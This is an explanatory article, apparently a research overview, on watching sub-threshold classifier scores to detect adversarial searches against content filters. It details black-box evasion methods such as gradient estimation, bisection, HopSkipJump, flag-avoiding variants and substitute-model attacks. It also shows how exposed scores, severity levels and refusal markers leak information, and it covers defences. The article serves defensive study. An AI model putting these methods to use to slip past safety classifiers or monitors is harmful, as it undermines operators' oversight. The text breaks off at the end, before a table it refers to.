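# Classifier scores just below the blocking threshold as a warning of adversarial search

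## What are sub-threshold scores, and when could they warn of an attack?

Companies that run AI models or publish user uploads often screen inputs with an automatic classifier. The classifier gives each input a score, and a higher score means the input is more likely to be something the service prohibits. The operator sets a threshold, and the service flags and blocks any input that scores at or above it. Any lower score is a sub-threshold score, and the service lets the input through.

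An attacker who cannot see inside a classifier can still try to get a prohibited input past it by sending an input, observing the answer, and sending a changed version. One input together with its answer is a query. An adversarial search is a series of queries, each guided by the previous answers, that aims to find an input the classifier wrongly lets through. Many of these queries may score close to the threshold, because the attacker is looking for the point where blocking stops. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017), which compares attacks on machine learning with attacks on digital watermarks (hidden patterns that a detector can find in an image or recording), argues that an attacker has to make an unusual number of queries near that point to locate it exactly. The operator can record the scores of all these queries, including the ones that were not blocked, and might be able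 to use them to detect the search before it succeeds.

Sub-threshold scores are readily available. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, describes a classifier that returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories of harm. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the classifier flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not. The other eleven scores are below 0.01. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and produces a harm score at every token (a word or piece of a word). It flags the text at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold.

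Operators choose the threshold by deciding how many refusals they will accept. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an account of Anthropic's filters, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set some thresholds so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in a collection of chat logs. A flag doesn't always lead to a refusal. In one of their designs, a classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes whatever it flags to a more accurate one. For simplicity, the example below assumes that every flag leads to a block.

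### What the block discards

Suppose a photo-sharing site scores every upload for graphic violence and blocks any that score 0.9 or higher. A few minutes of its log might look like this invented example.

| Query | Account | Image | Score | What the site does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A prohibited photograph | 0.98 | Blocks it |
| 2 | B | A beach at sunset | 0.02 | Posts it |
| 3 | A | The photograph from query 1, slightly altered | 0.96 | Blocks it |
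| 4 | A | The same, altered in another way | 0.92 | Blocks it |
| 5 | C | A still from a war film | 0.89 | Posts it |
| 6 | A | The photograph, heavily blurred | 0.89 | Posts it, but nobody can tell what it shows |
| 7 | A | The photograph, less blurred | 0.91 | Blocks it |
| 8 | A | The photograph, altered elsewhere | 0.86 | Posts it, and it is recognisable |

The site posts both the beach and the war film because their scores, 0.02 and 0.89, are below 0.9. The decision to post discards the difference between the scores, but the log preserves it. OpenAI advises developers to use the flag for a first decision and the scores for logging, audit trails and human review queues. OpenAI also warns that rules built on scores may need recalibration when it upgrades the classifier, so operators may have to change the range of scores they watch.

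A single score settles very little, however. Queries 5 and 6 both scored 0.89, and only one of them belongs to an attack. What separates them is the rest of account A's history, and a stateless classifier, which judges each query without regard to earlier ones, cannot use it. A stateful monitor keeps a record of earlier queries and judges new ones against it. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed such a monitor for image classifiers, with a separate history for each account. Their hypothesis was that the sequence of queries behind an attack looks different from the sequence an ordinary user produces, even where no single query does. (Both words have another sense as well: Alfano and colleagues call a classifier stateful when its score for one token draws on earlier tokens in the same conversation. The memory that matters here spans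 separate queries.)

The threshold is a number, 0.9, while the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's decision changes. If every possible image is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value, the boundary is the surface between the images the site would post and those it would block. Attackers can move through this space in many directions, but the log records only each image's score. Otherwise unrelated images, such as the film still and the blurred photograph, can have the same score. Where the score changes steeply, a tiny alteration to an image can lower its score from 0.97 to 0.30 without producing any score in between.

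A score monitor therefore needs a near-threshold margin, a chosen band around the threshold or just below it. For the photo site, the band might run from 0.85 to 0.95. The band has to be set relative to the threshold in use. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes an existing defence that counts a query as near the boundary when the classifier's two highest class probabilities are about equal. With two classes, that means about 0.5 each. This is right for a classifier that picks the likelier class, but on a site that blocks at 0.9, an image scoring 0.5 is far below the threshold.

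### Passing the classifier and getting something useful

Account A got past the filter at query 6 but gained nothing. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that whether an input gets flagged depends only on the classifier, not on what the input really is. The classifier can flag a photograph of a puppy and miss a prohibited image. An attack must, by definition, go unflagged to succeed, but many unflagged attempts still fail.

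The usual problem with attacks on images is that they damage the image. Quiring and colleagues note that anyone can remove a watermark by ruining the picture, but that removing it while keeping the picture usable is hard. With text, an attacker may reword a request until it no longer asks for anything harmful, and the classifier correctly lets it through. A reworded request may also keep its harmful meaning and pass the classifier, but the language model behind it may then refuse.

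A response that gets past a model's refusal may still contain little useful information, so *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) introduces a benchmark that scores how much a response to a forbidden request contains. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) adds that a response can avoid every stock phrase of refusal without answering the question. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes success as ranging from the model merely not refusing to its answer actually working. The stricter end requires an answer to be relevant to the harmful aim, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to follow.

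These failures give the operator a warning period, which runs from the first query that suggests an attack to the first success that is useful to the attacker. In the log above, query 1 might have been a mistake, but query 3, a near copy of a photograph the site had just blocked, is harder to explain innocently. By query 8 the attacker has what they wanted, so an alarm is most useful on queries 3, 4, 6 or 7.

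When the warning period ends depends on what result the attacker will accept. An attacker who would accept a blurred image would have finished at query 6. Research on image classifiers usually sets a limit on how much the altered image may differ from the original, and the attack succeeds once it finds an image within that limit that the classifier gets wrong. A looser limit ends the warning period sooner. Likewise, an attack on a language model leaves less time for a warning if it counts as successful at the first non-refusal than if it has to produce help that works. In practice, the operator does not know which standard the attacker is using.

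Lee and colleagues raise an objection to watching the boundary at all. They write that if an attacker has submitted queries close to it, a successful one is probably not far off. That would make the margin a poor place to look for early signs. The strength of this objection depends on where the search began.

### Searching downwards and searching upwards

Account A started with a prohibited photograph and altered it until the score fell. *Blacklight* (2020), which presents a defence for image classifiers, describes attacks that work this way, pushing the original input towards the wrong class, and others that start from an image already in that class and move it towards the original.

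*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) takes the second route. The search starts from an image that the classifier already puts in a different class from the original, and random noise often works. It then moves the image toward the original in small steps, keeping only the changes that leave it in a different class. Every image it keeps passes, but the early ones are useless because they still look like noise.

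On the photo site, an account D working this way might upload a harmless landscape and then blend in more and more of a prohibited photograph. The uploads could score 0.03, 0.35, 0.71, 0.93, 0.87, 0.88, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.87. In the last image the prohibited photograph is recognisable, and the site posts it.

Account A's record is mostly flags: 0.98, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.91. Only two of its scores fall below the threshold, and the second is the successful query. A monitor that watched only the band from 0.85 to 0.9 would have had one score to go on, the 0.89 at query 6. Account D drew two flags in nine queries, and three of its scores fell in that band before the successful one. Lee and colleagues' objection is therefore strong for a downward search, which reaches sub-threshold scores late. It is weaker for an upward search, which can spend a long time just under the threshold without succeeding.

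Attackers have a reason to prefer the upward route. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that flagged queries cost far more than others, since a flag can lead to the suspension of an account, and they write the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where the two Qs count all queries and flagged queries, c₀ is the small cost of sending anything, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flag. Account A paid 6c₀ + 4c_flagged and account D paid 9c₀ + 2c_flagged. D's search was longer, but it was cheaper as long as a flag costs more than one and a half times as much as an ordinary query. A service that punishes flags and ignores everything else pushes careful attackers towards the scores it is not watching.

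### What has to be true for the scores to warn

For sub-threshold scores to give a useful warning, three things have to hold:

1. The search has to reach the near-threshold margin before it succeeds.
2. Harmless use has to reach the margin less often, or in a different pattern.
3. The operator has to be able to group the queries that belong to one search.

A search may never produce scores just below the threshold. A successful input may score 0.05, like an ordinary input, if the score drops steeply or if the attacker finds a kind of input that the classifier never learned to recognise. Some attacks also send very few queries to the service. Chen and colleagues concede that their monitor cannot detect an attacker who prepares the input on a substitute model and submits only the finished version. The operator must also run the classifier itself to see the scores. If a watermark detector is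 part of a media player on the attacker's own computer, the attacker can carry out the whole search there, where nobody else can record it.

Harmless use near the threshold is common enough to be a problem. For example, people post stills from war films. Alfano and colleagues note that the line between legitimate and forbidden security work is often fine, because the same network scan can serve a defender or an attacker, and a professional may make such requests all day. Text that discusses harm in order to decline it can also be flagged, and OpenAI warns that this can happen to a model's own refusals. If account C is a film enthusiast who uploads twenty stills in an evening, a simple count of near-threshold scores will make C look more suspicious than A. A monitor might still tell them apart, because C's stills are different pictures, while A's are all versions of one picture.

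A patient attacker can most easily exploit the way uploads are grouped. If account A's six uploads had come from six accounts, each account would have had a history of one upload, and the one that scored 0.89 would have looked exactly like C. Chen and colleagues accept that attackers can open more accounts, and rely on each one requiring something such as a valid phone number or credit card. *Blacklight* avoids relying on accounts by comparing each new image with stored fingerprints of all recent images, whoever sent them.

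### How to tell whether a warning works

Three measures are common in this field. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that a monitor catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless queries, conversations or accounts that the monitor wrongly flags. Queries-to-detection is the number of queries an attacker makes before the monitor raises an alarm.

A monitor can have a high true positive rate even if it catches every attack a day late. *Blacklight* therefore counts an attack as detected only if the alarm comes before the attack succeeds. It also reports how many of an attack's queries the monitor catches, because an attacker who loses one account can continue from another with everything they have learned so far.

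A false positive rate means little unless the reader knows what it measures. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless queries and its errors are independent, an account that sends 1,000 harmless queries has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Lee and colleagues report rates per query in one experiment and per sequence of queries in another, and the two are not comparable. At one point they also define the false positive rate as the proportion of flagged queries that are not part of an attack, which is a different quantity. If a monitor flags 100 of 10,000 harmless queries and all of 100 hostile ones, it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless queries, but half of its alarms are false. The share of alarms that are false rises as attacks become rarer.

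Queries-to-detection should be compared with the length of the attack. Suppose the photo site raises an alarm at an account's third score between 0.85 and 0.95. It would catch account A on its fifth upload, one before the success, and account D on its sixth of nine. If the site waited for a fourth such score, the alarm for A would come on the successful upload, and would help only if the monitor ran before the image was posted. An average over many attacks can hide such late alarms, especially if it leaves out the attacks that the monitor never caught.

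## How does an attacker search a classifier that can only be queried?

Someone with a copy of a classifier can calculate how each pixel of an image affects the image's score. These sensitivities form the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image raises the score fastest. A small change in the opposite direction lowers it fastest. An attacker who can only send queries has to estimate that direction from the responses. A score-based attack uses the scores that the service returns, while a decision-based attack uses only whether the service blocked each query. The two kinds of attack produce very different patterns of queries near the threshold.

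### Estimating the gradient from scores

Take an invented filter that measures two features of an input, a and b, and blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more:

score = 0.3a + 0.7b

The attacker knows that the filter adds up weighted features but does not know the weights. If the service returns scores, the attacker can find the weights with three queries. An input with features a and b both at 0 scores 0. Raising a to 1 gives 0.3, and raising b to 1 instead gives 0.7. These increases are the weights, and none of the queries scored closer than 0.2 to the threshold.

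Images have far more than two features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in research, consists of 150,528 numbers. Changing them one at a time would take over 150,000 queries for one gradient, and the gradient changes as the image does. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the numbers at once, in random directions. They estimated the gradient at an image x as

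gradient ≈ (1 / 2nσ) × Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

Here P is the score, σ is a small step size, and each uᵢ is one of n random directions, a list of random numbers as long as the image. Each direction takes two queries, one on either side of x. The attacker adds uᵢ to the sum, scaled by the difference between the two scores, or subtracts it if the score is lower on the plus side.

On the two-feature filter, the direction (1, 1) changes the score by 1.0 per unit step and the direction (1, −1) changes it by −0.4. The average of 1.0 × (1, 1) and −0.4 × (1, −1) is (0.3, 0.7), which is exactly the filter's two weights. For an image of 150,528 numbers, a practical number of directions gives only a rough estimate, but that can be good enough for one step. The attacker moves every number in the image slightly in the estimated direction, trims any change that exceeds the permitted limit, and estimates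 again. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, trying to make the classifier report a randomly chosen wrong class for each. They succeeded with 99.2% of them, using a median of 11,550 queries.

A score-based search against a filter would probably produce flagged queries well before it produced scores just below the threshold. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that existing score-based attacks usually start from the prohibited input itself, so the filter blocks their queries. They also doubt that any security-critical system would show its scores to users. Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, argue that a score-based search must pass through a stage near the decision boundary, since one class's score has to fall while another's rises. They are right, but the stage can be short, because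 an attacker who already has a good estimate of the gradient may cross the threshold in one step.

### Estimating it from decisions

Now suppose that the filter reveals only whether it blocked the input. The attacker can hold a at 0 and look for the value of b at which blocking starts. The usual method is bisection, which tests the middle of the interval, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats. The search below starts from an interval of 0 to 2. Only the operator sees the scores.

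| Query | b | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | 0.7000 | Blocked |
| 2 | 0.5000 | 0.3500 | Passed |
| 3 | 0.7500 | 0.5250 | Blocked |
| 4 | 0.6250 | 0.4375 | Passed |
| 5 | 0.6875 | 0.4813 | Passed |
| 6 | 0.7188 | 0.5031 | Blocked |
| 7 | 0.7031 | 0.4922 | Passed |
| 8 | 0.7109 | 0.4977 | Passed |
| 9 | 0.7148 | 0.5004 | Blocked |
| 10 | 0.7129 | 0.4990 | Passed |

The crossing for b is at 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. Ten more queries with b at 0 locate the crossing for a at 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.67. Dividing 0.71 by 1.67 gives the ratio of the weights, 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. Decisions alone cannot reveal more than this ratio, because a filter with weights of 0.6 and 1.4 and a threshold of 1 would make the same decisions. An attacker who knows that the threshold is 0.5 can also work out the weights. The ratio is enough for evasion, because it shows that reducing b lowers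 the score more than twice as fast as reducing a.

The attacker needed twenty queries instead of three, and most of them scored close to the threshold. Each bisection halves the remaining interval, so the last five queries on each axis scored within 0.01 of 0.5. The filter blocked eight of the twenty.

Ten queries for each of 150,528 numbers would take 1.5 million queries, so practical attacks bisect along a single line and then explore the boundary around the point where the line crosses it. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from an image that passes and works back towards the original. At each step, it first tries a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original the same. If the result still passes, it tries a small move towards the original. If the boundary is flat at that scale, about half of the sideways moves should pass, so the attack shortens them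 when far fewer do and lengthens them when half or more do.

The Boundary Attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image on one ImageNet classifier before it could improve no further, but it produces usable images much sooner. In one example, it started with a photograph of a dalmatian and gradually changed it to resemble a photograph of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, people saw only a cat, but the classifier still labelled the image a dalmatian.

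Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, identified one source of waste: the Boundary Attack throws away every move that fails. Their own attack, usually known as HopSkipJump, uses the failures as well. It repeats four steps:

1. Bisect between an image that passes and the original until the image lies almost on the boundary.
2. Add many tiny random changes to that image, one at a time, and record whether each result passes.
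3. Combine the answers into a direction that leads away from the blocked side.
4. Move in that direction, halving the move until the result passes, and return to step 1.

The third step uses the formula

direction ≈ (1 / B) × Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b

where B is the number of random changes, δ is their size, each u_b is a random direction, and φ is +1 if the query passes and −1 if the classifier blocks it. It resembles the score-based estimator, but with only the sign of the answer in place of a measured difference. That makes each query less informative. If an attacker at the boundary of the two-feature filter tried only the four directions along the axes, the answers would give a and b equal importance. Averaged over many random directions, the result settles on the true ratio of 3 to 7. HopSkipJump tries 100 directions in its first round and more in later ones.

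The method works only at the boundary. Elsewhere, as Aithal and Li note, all small changes get the same answer, so the attacker learns nothing. Ilyas and colleagues estimated a gradient from labels without first bisecting to the boundary. They added random noise to an image many times and used how often the label stayed the same in place of the missing score. Their attack took a median of 2.7 million queries.

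HopSkipJump needs far fewer queries than the Boundary Attack to find an altered image close to the original. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared the two attacks on ImageNet by the ℓ2 (straight-line) distance between the altered image and the original. After 1,000 queries, the median distance was 9.75 for HopSkipJump and 36.86 for the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the medians were 0.84 and 2.71, respectively.

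### Paying for flags

Those comparisons count all queries equally, whereas the formula of Debenedetti and colleagues adds a penalty for each flagged query. They used this measure to evaluate existing attacks on ImageNet, treating the original image's class as the prohibited one. HopSkipJump needed 1,752 queries to bring the median ℓ2 distance down to 10, and 54% of them were flagged. The Boundary Attack needed 4,555, of which 84% were flagged.

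HopSkipJump spends 93% of its queries on the tiny random changes. At a flat boundary, about half of these must land on the blocked side, and the attacker cannot tell in advance which ones. When measuring the distance to the boundary along a line, however, the attacker can get fewer flags by making more queries. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Each floor is a small step from an image that passes towards the prohibited one, and a broken egg is a flag. Someone with one egg can only start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time, while someone with two can climb several floors at a time until the first egg breaks, then return to the last safe floor and continue one floor at a time.

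Researchers made HopSkipJump stealthier by replacing its yes-or-no tests with a search that moves along each random direction in small steps to measure the distance to the boundary. Each measurement triggers about one flag but gives a number instead of a yes or no. Changes of this kind cut flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3 across several attacks.

The modified attacks that minimise ℓ2 distance sent far more unflagged queries in order to avoid flags. The stealthiest, a modified HopSkipJump, drew 1.56 times fewer flags than the original on ImageNet but sent about 1,400 times as many unflagged queries. Two other modified ℓ2 attacks sent 350 to 400 times as many. Applying the HopSkipJump ratios to the counts above gives about 610 flags instead of 953, and 1.13 million unflagged queries instead of 799. This trade is worthwhile only if a flag is as bad for the attacker as 3,300 ordinary queries.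 Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that the true figure is between 1,000 and 10,000, so the trade may or may not be worthwhile. Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of $2.40 per thousand queries for one commercial filter. At that rate the extra queries would cost about $2,700, or $8 for every flag avoided.

Avoiding flags can take far fewer extra queries when the attacker limits the largest change to any one pixel value instead of the ℓ2 distance. Debenedetti and colleagues tried one such attack, RayS, on a commercial detector of sexual images. The stealthy version needed 311 queries, up from 225 for the ordinary version, but drew only 79 flags, down from 172. On a platform that restricts an account after seven violations, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. The altered images differed noticeably from the originals, but their content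 was still recognisable.

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that the earlier stealthy attacks treat unflagged queries as free. They estimate that stealthy HopSkipJump sends about a million of them for every 100 flags. On a platform that allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends an account after ten violations, the flags would use up 10 accounts and the posts about 400. (The ImageNet counts from Debenedetti and colleagues imply a lower ratio, nearer 185,000 unflagged queries per 100 flags, but that would still use up more accounts than the flags.)

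Their own method works however much more the attacker wants to avoid flagged queries than unflagged ones. If a flagged query counts as c unflagged ones, the search tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way along the interval, measured from the passing end. This is ordinary bisection when c is 1, and it becomes a climb in single steps when c is very large. When c was 1,000, bisection's query total, counted this way, was about 2.5 times that of their method. They also changed how HopSkipJump estimates its direction, centring the random changes on a point slightly inside the passing side so that fewer of them draw flags, and giving the blocked answers more weight to compensate. With both changes, attacks with the same query total left images up to 40% closer to the original in some settings.

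### Where the unflagged queries score

An attacker who tries to avoid flags shifts the search toward queries that the service lets through. Whether a monitor that watches scores just below the threshold picks up more of the search depends on where those queries score. The table below compares four ways of finding the crossing for b on the two-feature filter, all to the precision that bisection reached in ten queries.

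| Search | Queries | Flags | Unflagged queries scoring 0.45 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Testing a tenth of the way along (flagged queries cost nine times as much) | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Large steps, then small ones | 26 | 2 | 14 |
| Small steps only | 366 | 1 | 36 |

The fewer flags a search triggers, the more queries it makes just below the threshold. But the share of its queries that land there peaks at about half in the third row and falls to a tenth in the last, where the small steps are spread evenly from 0 upwards. A monitor that counts near-threshold scores would therefore do well against the slowest search, but one that measures their share of an account's queries might miss it.

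The claim that real attacks behave this way is an inference. Debenedetti and colleagues counted flagged queries, and Salmani and colleagues measured costs and distances, but neither team reported how close to the threshold the unflagged queries scored.

The inference rests partly on how the attacks work. HopSkipJump sets the size of its random changes to the remaining distance from the original divided by the number of values in the image. On ImageNet that is about a 150,000th of the distance, so nearly all of these queries must score almost exactly at the threshold unless the score changes extraordinarily steeply. In the analysis by Salmani and colleagues, shifting the centre of the tests makes little difference, because no test is further from a flat boundary than twice the size of the random changes. The stealthy attacks of Debenedetti and colleagues also begin most of their climbs near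 the boundary, at a point only 1% further from the original than the current boundary point, rather than at the far end as in the last row of the table.

The argument is somewhat weaker for real services, where images have whole-number pixel values and rounding erases steps this small. Against the commercial detector, Debenedetti and colleagues had to use steps of 1/255, the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record. Steps that large may skip much of a narrow margin.

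Experiments on defences offer some indirect support. *Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) defines a classifier's confidence as the highest probability it gives to any class. On a boundary between two classes, the two highest probabilities are equal, so confidence cannot exceed one half, whereas training pushes confidence on genuine images towards 1. Zimmer and colleagues therefore applied defences such as random noise only to inputs with low confidence. This improved robustness to one decision-based attack by up to 34%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Aithal and Li added noise to the classifier's output whenever confidence was below 0.3. On ImageNet, this cut the success rate of an attack by Ilyas and colleagues from 100% to 8%, and most other attacks succeeded even less often. Accuracy on ordinary images dropped by about one percentage point.

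These results show that the attacks depend on answers from the low-confidence region, but not how many queries fall there, since a few corrupted answers at the right moment could be enough to make a search fail. Aithal and Li ran the attacks with default settings, so an attacker who knew about the noise might do better, for instance by averaging repeated queries.

*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) comes closer to a direct measurement. It reports how often tiny random noise changed the classifier's decision on a query, across all the queries in several decision-based attacks on small images. The average was 22% with the weaker of two noise levels and 25% with the stronger. Noise added to an image on a flat boundary would change the decision half the time, so an average of 22% suggests that at least 44% of the queries were close enough to the boundary for the weaker noise to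 change the decision. However, these attacks made no effort to avoid flags, and an image close to the boundary does not necessarily have a score close to the threshold.

### Searches that leave little trace

Some attacks succeed with too few queries to form a pattern. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran a score-based attack that makes random changes to square patches of an image. Over 100 trials on small images, it needed an average of 63 queries against an ordinary classifier and 72 against one trained to resist such attacks. They then added a monitor that uses the *Blacklight* method to detect near-identical queries. Against the ordinary classifier, 24 of the 100 attacks still succeeded before the monitor raised an alarm, and those 24 took an average of 12 queries.

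An attacker can also search a substitute model and send the service only the result. Debenedetti and colleagues note that this draws no flags during the search, although it succeeds less often because an input tuned to the substitute does not fit the real classifier exactly. Training the substitute on the service's answers improves the fit but takes many queries, and some of the training examples must be prohibited inputs.

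Eykholt and colleagues describe how researchers did this to Proofpoint, an email security company that was attaching its classifier's scores to the headers of scanned messages. The researchers sent many emails, trained a copy of the classifier on the scores, and used the copy to design messages that evaded the original. Researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky did much the same to their own malware detector using only its verdicts. Attacks like these can involve many queries, but the queries don't have to resemble one another or score near the threshold, so an operator would be more likely to notice their number.

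Outside the laboratory, attackers may not run a search algorithm. Eykholt and colleagues cite a study that found people evading a commercial phishing detector relied on blurring, cropping and misspelling instead of published attacks. If a blurred logo gets through on the first attempt, the log holds a single score, which may be as low as an ordinary page's.

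## How much do exposed scores and refusals tell an attacker?

An attacker who could see the two-feature filter's scores learned its weights in three queries, while one who saw only decisions needed twenty to learn their ratio. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) looked for a general rule relating how much a service reveals in each answer to how many queries an attack takes. They measure information in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely.

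### A bound on the number of queries

Their bound is

minimum queries = log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

T is what the attacker wants to find out, such as whether an attempt succeeds or what a hidden instruction says. Z is everything the attacker can observe in the response to one query. The chance of error that the attacker will accept is ε. I(Z;T), the mutual information, is the average number of bits that one response reveals about T:

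I(Z;T) = average of log₂ [p(z,t) / (p(z) × p(t))]

Here p(z,t) is the probability that response z and value t occur together, and p(z) and p(t) are their separate probabilities. If the response is independent of T, the fraction is always 1 and the leak is zero.

Suppose the attacker accepts a 1% chance of error, so log₂(1/0.01) is about 6.64. The formula then gives about 664 queries if each response leaks 0.01 bit, and about 13 if each leaks 0.5 bit. Cutting the accepted error to 0.01% only doubles these numbers, so the query count depends much more on the leak per response than on the accuracy the attacker wants.

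The proof lets the attacker choose each query in the light of earlier answers. It assumes that T stays the same throughout, that the randomness in one response is independent of earlier queries and responses, and that no query leaks more than a fixed maximum. (In the strict version, this maximum replaces the average leak.)

The formula is better read as a scaling law, in which fifty times the leak means about a fiftieth of the queries, than as a source of exact query counts. If T is a yes-or-no fact and the service answers truthfully, one query is enough, but the formula gives 6.6. Noisy answers can also take fewer queries than the formula gives. An answer that is right 56% of the time leaks about 0.01 bit, and a majority vote over about 370 such independent answers is right 99% of the time. The formula also describes someone trying to learn a fact, whereas an attacker on a filter is trying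 to find an input. The attacker might know exactly where the filter stops blocking and still have no useful input that scores below that point.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the scaling on seven language models with three families of attack: extracting a model's hidden instructions, getting harmful answers (jailbreaking), and recovering text that a model had been made to forget. The attacker saw either the answer alone or the answer with token probabilities, the model's reasoning, or both. For attacks that adapted to earlier responses, the number of queries fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to the estimated leak. On a logarithmic plot, the average slope for each model was between −0.97 and −1.03, where −1 is exact inverse proportion. Extra information made little difference to attacks that only reworded a fixed request, for which the slopes ran from −0.32 to 0.26.

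Kaneko and Baldwin found that showing token probabilities or reasoning leaked about half a bit more information per query and cut the median number of queries needed for a jailbreak from thousands to tens. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that their attacks took about a thousand queries with the answer alone, a hundred with token probabilities and a few dozen with full reasoning. They stopped every attack at 2,000 queries, so "about a thousand" is probably a safer starting point than "thousands".

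These experiments provide limited evidence about content filters. A jailbreak counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the response, which does not show that the response was useful. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. None of the signals was a safety classifier's score, so the result applies to exposed scores only by analogy, though the analogy is reasonable.

### What services return

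A service can reveal information to an attacker through numeric scores, severity levels, token probabilities, visible reasoning, the refusal itself, or signs of which component refused. Current services differ widely in which of these they expose.

OpenAI's moderation classifier returns the most detail. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists a flag and score for each category, an overall flag and, where relevant, whether the text or the image triggered the category. In OpenAI's example response, the scores have fifteen or more significant digits, even for categories that the classifier did not flag. Scores that precise can show changes far too small to alter the decision.

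Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety returns coarser scores. According to Microsoft's *QuickStart*, it rates text for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence in whole numbers, either from 0 to 7 or using only 0, 2, 4 and 6. The developer chooses which levels to reject. If the developer has supplied a list of banned terms, the response includes any entry that matched.

Anthropic returns no score for its Claude models. Its *Handle streaming refusals* describes a refusal marker that comes with a policy category, such as "cyber", and a one-sentence explanation. These details can be missing, in which case the developer learns only that a classifier refused.

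The format of the response also shows which component stopped a request. A classifier block returns the refusal marker, a failed validation check returns an error code, and a refusal by the model itself appears as ordinary text. A classifier can also stop an answer partway through, so the developer may see how far it had got. Developers need these distinctions to handle each case, but an attacker can use them to learn which safeguard an attempt has passed.

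Kaneko and Baldwin note that many language model services show users the model's reasoning or its token probabilities for transparency. But Anthropic returns only a summary of Claude's reasoning, never the raw text, and on many models it omits even the summary by default.

All of these interfaces serve developers, who decide what to pass on to their users. A photo site can receive a sixteen-digit score and tell the uploader only that the upload failed. This protects the site less if the attacker knows which classifier it uses. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, so an attacker could open a developer account, use the full scores there to search for an image that passes, and send the site only the finished image. Only OpenAI would then have a record of the search.

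### Withholding and rounding scores

The simplest remedy is to return only the decision. An attacker then learns nothing by repeating a query, because a fixed classifier gives the same answer each time. Varying the input slightly does help, as in the label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues, but it requires far more queries than an attack that uses scores.

Rounding a score reduces how much it tells an attacker without hiding it entirely. An answer with k possible values can carry at most log₂ k bits. A yes or no therefore carries at most one bit, while Microsoft's shorter scale carries at most two bits per category and its full scale at most three. A score rounded to two decimal places has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits. Most answers carry much less than these limits because the attacker can partly predict them.

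Rounding limits honest developers' choice of threshold. A developer using Microsoft's shorter scale can reject text from level 2, 4 or 6 upwards but cannot set a cut-off between those levels. Most sites could probably accept this limit.

Rounding has a less obvious drawback for the operator, however, because an attacker can search for the boundary between any two steps in the published scale. Suppose the two-feature filter reports "low" for scores below 0.25, "medium" from 0.25 up to 0.5, and blocks anything higher. The attacker can bisect between low and medium instead of between passing and blocked, which draws no flags, compared with eight for bisecting at the blocking threshold. The score crosses from low to medium at about 0.36 for b and 0.83 for a, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.43, the same ratio of weights as before.

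It also leaves no scores near the blocking threshold, since its queries close in on 0.25, so a monitor watching the band around 0.5 would miss it. An operator who publishes severity levels therefore has to watch every step in the scale, not just the one where blocking starts. The method works perfectly here because the filter uses the same weights at every score. A real classifier may respond to different features at low scores than at high ones, so what an attacker learns at a lower step may not apply at the blocking threshold.

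### Adding noise near the boundary

A defender can disrupt a search by adding noise to the scores rather than removing them. Aithal and Li's defence adds a separate random number, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, to each class probability when the highest one is below a chosen limit.

The defense adds noise to answers whose highest probability is below a limit, which was chosen so that the noise would do the least harm. By the paper's calculation, a classifier with 1,000 classes is almost never right when its highest probability is below 0.32, so scrambling those answers loses little. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point at a limit of 0.3 and by nearly 5 points at limits above 0.6. A limit of 0.1 was too low to be safe, since one attack still succeeded 69% of the time.

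The defence draws new noise for every query, so an attacker can send the same input repeatedly and average the answers. Averaging 100 scores reduces the noise from 0.1 to 0.01. If the service returns only decisions, the attacker can take a majority vote. The table shows how many queries this would take on a filter that blocks at 0.5 after adding noise of the same size to its score.

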